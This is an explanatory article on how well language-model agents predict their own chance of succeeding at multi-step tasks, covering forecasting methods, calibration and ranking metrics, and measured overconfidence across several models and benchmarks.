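# Planning Miscalibration in Language-Model Agents: Why Wrong Predictions of Success Survive Correct Execution, and What Calibration-Aware Planning Can Do

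## Agents, plans and predictions of success

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that works on a task over several steps. It chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses the next action. The tool may be a search engine, a code interpreter or an airline's booking system. People use these agents to look things up, fix software and change reservations.

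An agent's predicted success is the probability it gives, when asked before or during a task, that it will solve the task. These predictions tend to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review coding work produced by agents running on the same model. One model's estimates of the chance of success averaged 77%, while the true success rate was 22%.

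### One question, step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, published the record of their agent system, AgentFlow, working on a question about Handel's *Messiah*. The question was which part deals with the birth of the child whom the gospels place in Bethlehem, and the answer is Part I.

The agent's goal was to find out which part of the oratorio refers to the birth, and its first action was to send the whole question to a Wikipedia search tool. The search ran, but it returned pages such as "Historical Jesus" and "Advent", none of which held the answer. A second attempt also failed to find it. The agent then cut the query down to a few keywords, and the results included pages on the structure of the *Messiah*. It hesitated and repeated the failed query before changing tools on the seventh step. It then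 opened the encyclopedia's article on the *Messiah* directly, searched that page using the question, and got the answer "Part I".

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a goal and the action meant to reach it. Each plan covers one move, and the agent makes a new one each turn. The tool's output, called an observation, goes into the agent's memory and shapes the next plan. The loop runs until the agent judges that it has enough information to answer or reaches its turn limit. The full record of the attempt is called its trajectory.

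Many systems split the loop between parts with separate jobs. In AgentFlow, a planner sets the goal and picks the tool, and an executor calls it. A verifier then checks whether the result is valid and whether the memory holds enough to answer, and a generator writes the answer. In the main experiments, all four were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though Li and colleagues trained only the planner. "Planner" and "executor" are therefore roles, and one model can fill both. Separating them helps an investigator work out, after a failure, whether the agent chose badly or carried out a good choice badly.

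The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations. The model makes and revises its plans in the thoughts, which only add to the text it reads next and change nothing in the outside world.

### The answer, the next step and the whole task

Suppose someone had interrupted the Handel search and asked the agent whether things were going well. That could mean several things.

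An agent's confidence could refer to three things. It could be confidence that "Part I" is the right answer. That is a judgment about Handel, which requires an answer to have been proposed already, and the agent could judge a stranger's answer in the same way. It could also be confidence that another Wikipedia search is the right next step, or that this attempt will end with the task solved. Predicted success refers to the last of these, which depends on everything that has yet to happen, including what the tools will return.

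These judgments can easily differ. The opening search was a sensible step that made no progress, yet the attempt succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined in long tasks, because many paths lead to the goal and several actions may be right at the same moment. Only the final outcome gives a clean label. Hathidara therefore asks the agent, at each step, for the probability that the whole attempt will succeed given the history so far. Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to training. Because the value of an action may show only several turns later, they gave every action in an attempt the same reward, which depended on whether the final answer was correct.

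Multiplying the chances of the individual steps can underestimate or overestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. If ten steps each had an independent 95% chance of going right, and all ten had to, the product would be about 60%. The product can be too low because agents recover from bad steps, as the Handel agent did, and too high because a task can fail even when every step goes right.

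Some of the uncertainty about whether an agent will succeed comes from outside the agent. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the uncertainty of a trajectory as a sum. The first term is the uncertainty in the task and the user's first request, and each turn adds the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the observation that follows. Most earlier methods measured only one term of this sum, the uncertainty of an answer to a fixed question. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights may know exactly how to make a reservation but have no idea which dates or budget the customer has in mind.

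### What makes a forecast good

A plumber makes the same kind of forecast when she tells each customer her chance of fixing the leak on the first visit. Suppose she takes 100 jobs, gives a 90% chance each time and fixes 60 of the leaks on the first visit.

Her overconfidence is her average forecast minus her actual success rate, which is 30 points here. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If she were calibrated, about nine in ten of the jobs she rates at 90% would work out, but fewer do. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to jobs that will succeed than to jobs that will fail. She has none, because she gives every customer the same figure.

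Suppose she looks up her record and starts telling everybody 60%. If her success rate holds, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide which leaks to send her to. Suppose instead that she says 95% for fifty jobs that look easy and 85% for fifty that look hard, then fixes 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones. Her average forecast is again 90%, as inflated as before. But she gave higher numbers to the group of jobs she fixed more often, so a customer who knew her habits could adjust her forecasts downward and still use them.

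*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that poor calibration leads users to trust an agent too much or too little, while good discrimination lets them set a threshold above which they accept its work. A single score can hide which of the two is poor, so they need separate measures, each with its own pitfalls.

### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Research on this began with questions that a model answers in a single response. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied two kinds of self-assessment. In the first, called P(True), the model proposed an answer, was shown that answer again and gave a probability that it was true. In the second, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", the model was given only the question and estimated the probability that it knew the answer.

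To teach a model P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 of its answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were right as the training target. A question with 20 right answers had a target of two thirds. The larger models' predictions were very well calibrated on trivia questions they hadn't seen in training. On other kinds of task, such as arithmetic and writing short programs, a model that had learned P(IK) from trivia alone could still distinguish to some extent between what it could and couldn't do, but its calibration was often poor. It mostly underestimated its chances on these tasks, so language models are not always overconfident. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a document relevant to the question.

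Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model that predicts its own success well may have learned how hard questions are in general, and little about itself. The field still faces this problem. They compared two models of similar ability but different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions reflected at least some self-knowledge.

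Most later work studied a model's confidence in an answer it had already given. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied confidence in advance. They asked models to estimate their chances of success on short Python tasks before any attempt, and on longer software repairs after every tool call. On the short tasks, every model was overconfident, yet most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

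Kaddour and colleagues then gave the agent version of the question a name. P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", is the probability that an agent running on a given model will succeed at a given task, conditional on some specified information:

P(IS) = P(agent on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | information *I*)

P(IK) covers questions such as whether the model knows the capital of France, while P(IS) covers tasks such as fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. The information term matters a good deal because the forecaster may have only the task description and the existing code, or it may have half a trajectory or the finished work. The word "I" is slightly inaccurate, because in the experiments one agent does the work and another agent, using the same model with different instructions, makes the forecast.

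In their opening story, a software engineer wants an agent to repair a login service and first asks for the odds of success. The estimate is 72%. A second agent monitors the work and estimates 78%, and a reviewer of the finished patch estimates 92%. The engineer thinks this is too optimistic and asks another reviewer to look for faults. That reviewer estimates 85%, but the patch fails. This single failure doesn't show overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster should be wrong in about 15 of every 100 cases given 85% odds. The evidence for overconfidence comes from the 100 coding tasks behind the story, where all three models tested predicted far more success than they had.

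### Why ask before acting

A prediction of success made after the work is done can still keep a bad patch out of a product, but it can't recover the time or money spent or reverse an irreversible action. Oh and colleagues note that agents now make costly bookings, change databases and run irreversible commands. The flight agent in their example should detect its uncertainty early enough to ask about the dates before it pays.

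Another, more ordinary use of these predictions is to decide how much effort a task deserves. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone, because a system could use the estimate to set the number of turns and the amount of thinking, or to pass the task to a stronger model. Every model tested overestimated its chance of success, and the smaller models' estimates were less reliable. This is a problem because smaller models are the ones that need to hand tasks over, and deciding when to do so requires a reliable estimate.

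An agent that overestimates its chance of success can lose money even if it reasons correctly from that estimate. Suppose a job pays a dollar if the agent succeeds and costs a dollar if it fails, so it is worth taking only when the chance of success is above one half. An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time but succeeds only 30% of the time will accept every such job and lose an average of 40 cents per job. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts on these terms and found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high.

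Better forecasts would also carry a risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed move can lead to detection, is more dangerous if it can predict which moves will fail.

### Failing without an error

Some failures are obvious. In another record that Li and colleagues published, an agent had to calculate a check digit, and its code stopped with the same error message seven times in a row. Anyone reading the log can see what went wrong, and a monitoring program could in principle detect it too.

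Wang and colleagues study a less obvious kind of failure. In one of their cases, an agent was asked about the whistleblowers at Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after its technology proved not to work. The planner assumed that it could find and verify a complete list of these people and their connections to senior US officials, and it ran one Google search after another to do so. No authoritative list existed, so better searching would not have helped. The agent got its answer only after it stopped looking for a complete list and settled for confirmed whistleblowers, such as Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, whom it could check in ordinary sources.

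The error was the agent's belief that the plan could work. Wang and colleagues call this epistemic miscalibration in planning, or planning miscalibration for short. Their two published cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Yao and colleagues provide a rough early hint. They read a sample of ReAct's failed attempts at questions like the Handel one, and in 23% of them the search had returned either nothing or nothing useful. That figure is weak evidence of the rate today, because it comes from a 2022 model with a deliberately crude search tool, and some of the searches may have been badly worded. It does show that a working tool can return useless results quite often.

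An agent can carry out its whole plan without an error and still fail at a task it expected to solve. Neither a better executor nor a check for error messages would have helped with the Theranos question.

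## How to ask an agent for its chance of success and score the answer

An agent can be asked whether it will succeed in one line of text. Interpreting the answer is harder, because an estimate of 80% can be far too high or slightly too low depending on the exact question.

### Define the event

A probability has to refer to an event that later either happens or doesn't. "The agent fixes the bug" leaves open which model does the work, which tools it has, how many tries it gets, and who decides whether the bug is fixed.

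These details can change the true success rate a lot. A model works through a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. *Blind Spots* tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 100 command-line tasks with four harnesses. The model solved 43.1% with one harness and 25.0% with another. But the forecasting prompt described the setting only as "a terminal environment", so the model couldn't adjust its forecasts for the harness. With the worse of these two harnesses, its forecasts would have been 18 percentage points further from the truth.

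The right forecast also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Tmax-9B, another small model in that study, solved 55.1% of the tasks on an average try and 84.0% at least once in 32 tries. An 80% forecast would be much too high for one try and slightly too low for 32. Barkan and colleagues asked about "a single attempt" on their short Python tasks. On the longer software repairs, they told the model it could make 70 tool calls and updated it after each call on how many it had used.

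On coding tasks, a set of tests usually decides whether the agent succeeded. On other tasks, the evaluator has to write a rule for what counts as success. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent look up the answers to 300 questions. They accepted loose matches to the correct answer and counted 12 runs that never produced an answer as failures. Stricter matching would have made the same forecasts look more overconfident.

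### Choose when to ask

The forecast that takes the least compute uses only the task description. Kaddour and colleagues also let their forecaster read and search the code and its history before any work began, but it couldn't run or change anything. They worried that if it could try out solutions, it would anchor on its own half-finished attempt and stop assessing how hard the task was.

Another option is to ask after the agent has chosen its next action. Hathidara had the agent write that action on one line and its chance of completing the whole task on the next. Even the first forecast therefore came after the agent had chosen its first action, though before it had seen any result.

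Many current models make it hard to get a forecast before the attempt. They write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and a short Python function fits easily inside it, so a model could solve the task there and then report a "forecast" that is really a judgment of finished work. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero on their short tasks. They list this as a significant limitation, because the results describe the models with their reasoning switched off. The longer repairs avoid the problem because an agent has to open files and run commands to fix a bug in a large codebase, which it can't do inside one stretch of hidden reasoning. For those repairs, the researchers left reasoning on in four of the ten model set-ups.

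| Study | Tasks | What the forecaster had | Estimates | Attempts behind each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, short tasks | 1,140 Python tasks | Task text | One, before the attempt | One, in a separate session |
| Barkan and colleagues, long tasks | 499 software repairs | Everything so far in the attempt | One after every tool call, one after submission | The same attempt |
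| Kaddour and colleagues | 100 software repairs | Code to read, a partial attempt or a finished patch | Before, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after | One |
| *Blind Spots* | 189 command-line tasks | Task text | Five before the attempt, averaged | Up to 32 |

The checkpoints that Kaddour and colleagues used, such as the point where a quarter of the steps are done, can be found only in a recording of a finished run. As Lin and colleagues point out, nobody knows how long a run will be until it is over. A monitor that decides whether to stop a live agent has to use the number of steps so far instead, as Barkan and colleagues did.

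Runs end at different times, so scoring estimates at each step requires a way to handle runs that have already ended. If an agent submitted its repair after 30 calls, Barkan and colleagues copied its last estimate into the remaining 40 steps. The score at every step then covers the same tasks, but some of the late estimates are old. Lin and colleagues instead score each step using only the runs that reached it. Those estimates are current, but the later ones come from fewer and less typical runs, because easy tasks tend to finish early.

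### Get a usable number

Barkan and colleagues wanted considered answers without telling the model outright to avoid overconfidence. On the short tasks, they warned it that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". On the long ones, they told it that they would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it fixed the bug. Prompt wording can change the estimates, so forecasts from different prompts aren't directly comparable. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, got lower estimates when they told reviewers to look for faults than when they asked whether a patch was correct.

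Researchers usually ask for the chance of success as a percentage or a decimal between 0 and 1. They can also ask for a rating, such as 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues have agents evaluate candidate plans without asking for a chance of success. Ratings are enough to rank plans, but a 4 out of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, and researchers can't check it against a success rate until they have measured how often plans rated 4 succeed.

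Some replies contain no usable number, and how these are scored can change the result. Hathidara treated a missing or garbled estimate as 50%. Under this rule, an untrained model's forecasts looked little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.517 on recorded games from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. Counting only the steps where the model gave a proper estimate raised the AUROC to 0.610. Both figures are valid, but the lower figure mostly measures whether the model follows the format.

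A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Blind Spots* asked five times per task, with the randomness of the model's output raised to a standard level, and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation but can't remove an error that all five answers share.

Repeating the attempts also makes it possible to judge a single forecast. In one of the team's tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. If each had made only one attempt and failed, nobody could have said which forecast was reasonable.

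The coding contracts of Barkan and colleagues suggest that a model's stated chance of success is related to how it acts. The models' decisions roughly fitted their own estimates. For each level of profit a model had reached, a single cut-off in its stated probability reproduced nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline. A stated estimate doesn't have to reflect an inner belief to be useful, but it helps that the model's decisions are consistent with it.

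Researchers can avoid asking for a number. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) applies methods that work on single answers to whole attempts. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to each fragment of text as it wrote its actions, and combine them across turns by taking the average or the least confident turn. Others run the task again and measure how far the attempts agree. If one attempt searches for flights and books one, while another searches and cancels, they share one of three kinds of action, so their agreement is one third. The paper also has the model read the transcript and judge whether it succeeded.

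Agreement between attempts was often the best signal, but no method was reliable for every model and task. Measuring agreement requires several full attempts, while a stated forecast requires only one reply. Agreement can also be misleading, because an agent that makes the same infeasible plan every time will show perfect agreement.

### Score ten forecasts

Suppose an agent forecasts its chance of success on each of ten tasks and then attempts them all. It forecasts 90% for five tasks and solves three of them. It forecasts 70% for the other five and solves one.

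The agent's mean forecast is 0.80 and its success rate, or base rate, is 0.40, so its overconfidence, the difference between the two, is 0.40. Opposite errors cancel in this measure. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of five tasks and solves three, then forecasts 10% on each of five others and solves two, its overconfidence is zero, even though its forecast for each group is 30 points away from its success rate on that group.

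Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this by taking the size of each gap and ignoring its direction. One sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean forecast in the bin|

In the ten-task example, the gaps are 0.30 for the tasks given 90% and 0.50 for those given 70%. Each bin holds half the tasks, so the ECE is 0.40. It equals the overconfidence because the agent's predictions were too high in both bins.

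The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each forecast and what happened, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. A task given 90% adds 0.01 if the agent solves it and 0.81 if it fails. A task given 70% adds 0.09 or 0.49. The ten squared errors sum to 3.70, so the score is 0.37.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether the forecasts put the tasks in the right order. One compares every success with every failure:

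AUROC = P(the success had the higher forecast) + ½ P(the two forecasts were equal)

Pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs and the lower forecast in 2, and the forecasts are tied in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

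Now compare these forecasts with two others for the same ten tasks.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five tasks, 70% for five | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 60% for the first five, 20% for the others | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Like the plumber's 60% for every customer, the constant forecast is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between tasks. Its Brier score is still much better than the agent's own. The last row shows the agent's forecasts with the numbers corrected and the order unchanged. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on order, so even halving every forecast wouldn't affect it.

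The Brier score reflects both qualities, and Lin and colleagues describe how to separate them. The agent's score of 0.37 is 0.24 from the base rate, plus 0.17 for poor calibration, minus 0.04 for telling the better group from the worse. The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to report a probability other than the one it believes. If the true chance of success is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

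A Brier score means little without the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate *q* gives a score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 for a 40% success rate and about 0.05 for a 5% rate. GLM-5.2, the strongest model in *Blind Spots*, solved 72.8% of its attempts on the 100-task set and had a Brier score of 0.21. That was better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but slightly worse than the 0.20 that a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored.

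Lin and colleagues warn that changing the number of bins or their boundaries can change which model has the better ECE. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of five tasks a 50% chance, the closest it can come to that rate is solving two or three of them, so that bin will show a gap of at least 10 points.

### Why step forecasts don't multiply

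Multiplying step forecasts can misjudge a whole task. One reason is that agents can recover from bad steps, as the Handel agent did. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying can fail even when there is no recovery and every step forecast is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a forecast of 1/2 for each is calibrated. The product of the forecasts is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the step forecasts are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the task can never succeed.

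What the product leaves out is how the steps depend on each other. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The coin examples are the extreme cases, with *ρ* equal to 1 and −1. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their correlation is 0.5, the product is 81%, but the true chance that both succeed is 85.5%.

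The chance that both steps succeed is the chance that step one succeeds times the chance that step two succeeds *given that step one did*. This is 1/2 × 1 under the first coin rule and 1/2 × 0 under the second. The conditional chance is hard to estimate because it requires records of runs where every earlier step succeeded, and these become rare in long tasks.

The coin argument depends on what counts as a successful step. Under the second rule, if the coin lands heads, step one meets its own goal but step two is certain to fail. The paradox would disappear if a step counted as a failure whenever it left no way to complete the task. But then judging a step would require knowing whether the task can still succeed, which was the original question.

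Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps on ALFWorld, where a planning program can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as good if it didn't increase that distance. For one small model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no bad steps, but 62% of runs had none. The estimate was too low because good steps tended to occur in the same runs.

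Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also give too high a figure. In another of their experiments, an agent answered chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains when the confidences were multiplied. Most of the error for whole chains came from overconfidence on the single questions, which multiplication made worse. Asking the agent directly for its chance of success on the whole task avoids both problems.

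### Score forecasts made along the way

If after every step an agent forecasts its chance of finishing the task, one attempt produces several forecasts and a single outcome. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) for this case. It pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its attempt, pools the pairs from all attempts and steps, and computes ECE as before. For example, forecasts of 70% at step two and 40% at step five are both compared with the same eventual success or failure.

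Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at the first step of 50 runs, and 40 of them succeed. It forecasts 60% at the fifth step of another 50 runs, and only 20 succeed. Since 60 of the 100 runs succeed, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, even though they were 20 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the fifth.

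Something close to this happened in the question-answering experiment. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could take up to six steps and made 954 forecasts over 300 runs. Its TC-ECE was 0.125. Its mean forecast was 16.6 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32.0 points above it at the sixth, with the signed difference rising at every step. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the last figure is rough, but the forecasts from the late steps taken together were also clearly overconfident.

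Lin and colleagues therefore recommend computing ECE separately for each step and reporting the average and the worst, but they found that this wasn't enough. Small groups push ECE upward, so the worst step will look bad even for a good forecaster. They simulated a forecaster that was calibrated at every step, and its worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled TC-ECE, compared with 2.3 times for the real agent. The shift from forecasts that were too low to forecasts that were too high showed up only in the signed difference between mean forecast and success rate at each step.

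Grouping the steps differently can reverse the result. Forecasts at the first step had looked underconfident, but when the researchers sorted forecasts by the fraction of the run completed, those in the opening quarter looked overconfident. Most runs had only three steps, so their first step fell a third of the way through, outside the opening quarter. The opening quarter contained the first steps of the few long runs, and most of those runs failed.

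### Separate easy tasks, late steps and real foresight

An AUROC computed over many steps can be high for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Hathidara gives three reasons a successful attempt's forecasts may be higher than a failed one's: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. A controller deciding whether to abandon an attempt needs forecasts that reflect how well the attempt is going, so Hathidara computes AUROC in several ways that differ only in which steps they compare.

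*Pooled AUROC* compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one, across all tasks. It mixes everything together.

*Between-task AUROC* replaces each forecast with the agent's mean forecast for that task. Comparisons within a task become ties, so a high value shows that the agent gives higher forecasts to the tasks it solves more often.

*Within-task AUROC* compares forecasts from successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages the results over tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't contribute to the score. A stricter version compares only forecasts made at the same step number, so the number of steps taken can't contribute either.

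As a check, Hathidara repeats these calculations with a "forecaster" that uses only the step number and gives earlier steps higher scores. This forecaster should be useless, but on 128 ALFWorld tasks its pooled AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the forecasts of an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent that attempted them.

Successful attempts end when the agent reaches its goal, while failed ones tend to carry on. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but those attempts contained only about 6% of all steps. Almost every late step came from a failed attempt, so predicting a higher chance of success at earlier steps scored well. This doesn't help a controller at step three, when it can't yet know whether the attempt will be long.

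Using only the first three steps of each attempt removes most of this advantage. Over those steps, the step number scored 0.499, no better than guessing, while the agent's forecasts scored 0.689. The forecasts were fairly good at separating tasks the agent could solve from tasks it couldn't (between-task AUROC 0.825), but much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task (within-task AUROC 0.606).

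The within-task figure of 0.606 is uncertain because it can use only tasks where the agent both succeeded and failed. Only 20 of the 128 tasks qualified, which left an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. The between-task figure matters more for deciding which tasks to give the agent, while the within-task figure, which is harder to measure, matters for deciding whether to stop an attempt and start again.

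Lin and colleagues also compare forecasts with a simple baseline built from the step number. They warn against giving this baseline the total length of the run, which isn't available during a live run. In their question-answering experiment, 77% of the three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

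### How many tasks it takes

On the 100 software repairs that Kaddour and colleagues used, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before starting work had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), and its estimates afterward had an AUROC of 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70). The early forecasts may therefore have been fairly useful for telling successes from failures, or no better than chance. The intervals overlap so much that this experiment alone can't establish whether the early forecasts were better than the later estimates.

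They got these intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It is wide because the precision of an AUROC estimate depends on the number of successes as well as the number of tasks. This model solved about 35 of the 100 tasks, and another solved only 22. Bouchard and Chauhan had the same problem with sets of 50 to 200 tasks. Their intervals typically extended 0.10 on either side, even after they excluded cases with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and they treat their rankings of methods as descriptive.

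More forecasts per task don't solve this. Ten forecasts from one attempt share an outcome, so Lin and colleagues resample whole attempts rather than single steps. Repeated attempts at one task share its difficulty, so *Blind Spots* resampled tasks even though it had up to 32 attempts at each. Two sets of forecasts for the same tasks should also be compared directly on the same resamples, because an unusually hard sample of tasks affects both.

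One hundred tasks are enough to detect gross overconfidence. With a true success rate near 35%, chance moves the observed rate by about 9 points either way, while GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the work were 35 points too high on average. Measuring how well forecasts rank tasks requires a larger sample. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the width of an interval, so narrowing the interval around the ranking score of 0.62 to about 0.06 on either side would take about 400 tasks.

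## How far off agents' predictions are

Agents that forecast their success before starting work usually overestimate it, often by a wide margin. The table shows average forecasts for six models on three sets of tasks. The command-line results come from *Blind Spots*, and the software-repair results come from Kaddour and colleagues.

| Model | Tasks | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap in points |
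|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite (100 command-line tasks) | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder command-line tasks) | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 70% | 35% | 35 |
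| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 |

These gaps measure total error. The studies in this section compare a forecast with whether the agent solved the task, and none of them controlled for execution errors. A failure counts equally against the forecast whether the plan could never have worked, the agent got a command wrong while following a good plan, or the test that graded the work was faulty. The figures show how far to discount an agent's forecast, but not how much of the error is planning miscalibration.

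Faulty tasks probably account for some of the error on the repairs. SWE-bench Pro tasks require large changes to real codebases, averaging 107 lines across about four files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up version, includes a task that no tested system had solved under the old instructions, which left out a required fallback. Once the instructions stated the fallback, all five systems in the new test solved the task. An agent that gave this task an 80% chance under the old wording would have been wrong about the result, but it could not have known about the missing requirement. The number of such tasks among the 100 repairs is unknown.

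### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues tested the widest range of models. They found overconfidence in all three families they tried (Llama, GPT and Claude) on short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection.

The errors are large and lean toward overconfidence. Across all the models and ways of asking that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the forecasts for failed repairs were at 70% or above, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful repairs were below 30%. For each of the three models, using its overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have given a better (lower) Brier score than the forecasts it made before the work: 0.23 instead of 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.20 instead of 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.17 instead of 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro.

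Asking another model for its forecast would have helped very little. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting success, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks before the work began, and that shared prediction was correct on only 13% of those tasks.

The command-line forecasts tracked difficulty better. All three models in *Blind Spots* lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 percentage points lower there, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. The forecasts were still too high on both benchmarks. Forecasts also varied with success rates on single tasks. On one that involved registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 gave itself 96% and succeeded 29 times.

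Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the repairs averaged 99%, so almost every task must have received nearly the same number. The forecasts barely separated easy repairs from hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Subtracting 77 points from every forecast would correct the average but wouldn't help anyone choose which repairs to hand over.

None of this shows that people would do better. Barkan and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, because paying programmers to attempt the long tasks would have cost too much. They point to work by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, where models were typically about as good as people, or better, at predicting which ones they would get right.

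### As the work goes on

Most models did not forecast better after they had opened the files and tried a few things, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

Their 499 long repairs came from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of problems from real codebases. They tested five OpenAI set-ups and five Claude ones. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

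The results for ranking were more mixed. All the OpenAI set-ups except GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort got better at telling successes from failures as the work went on. The Sonnet models improved at first and then fell below where they had started. Their confidence initially rose faster on repairs they would complete than on repairs they would fail, which separated the two groups. But it kept rising on the repairs they would fail, and the gap shrank.

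Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts moved in the opposite direction during the work. These are the average forecasts at each point:

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

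Confidence fell over the course of the run in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs. It fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. The average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts dropped slightly more in the runs that succeeded, by an average of 46 points, compared with 38 points in the ones that failed.

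A shrinking average error can mislead. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast was only 10 percentage points below its success rate, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The average had moved closer to the true rate without the model getting any better at picking out the failures.

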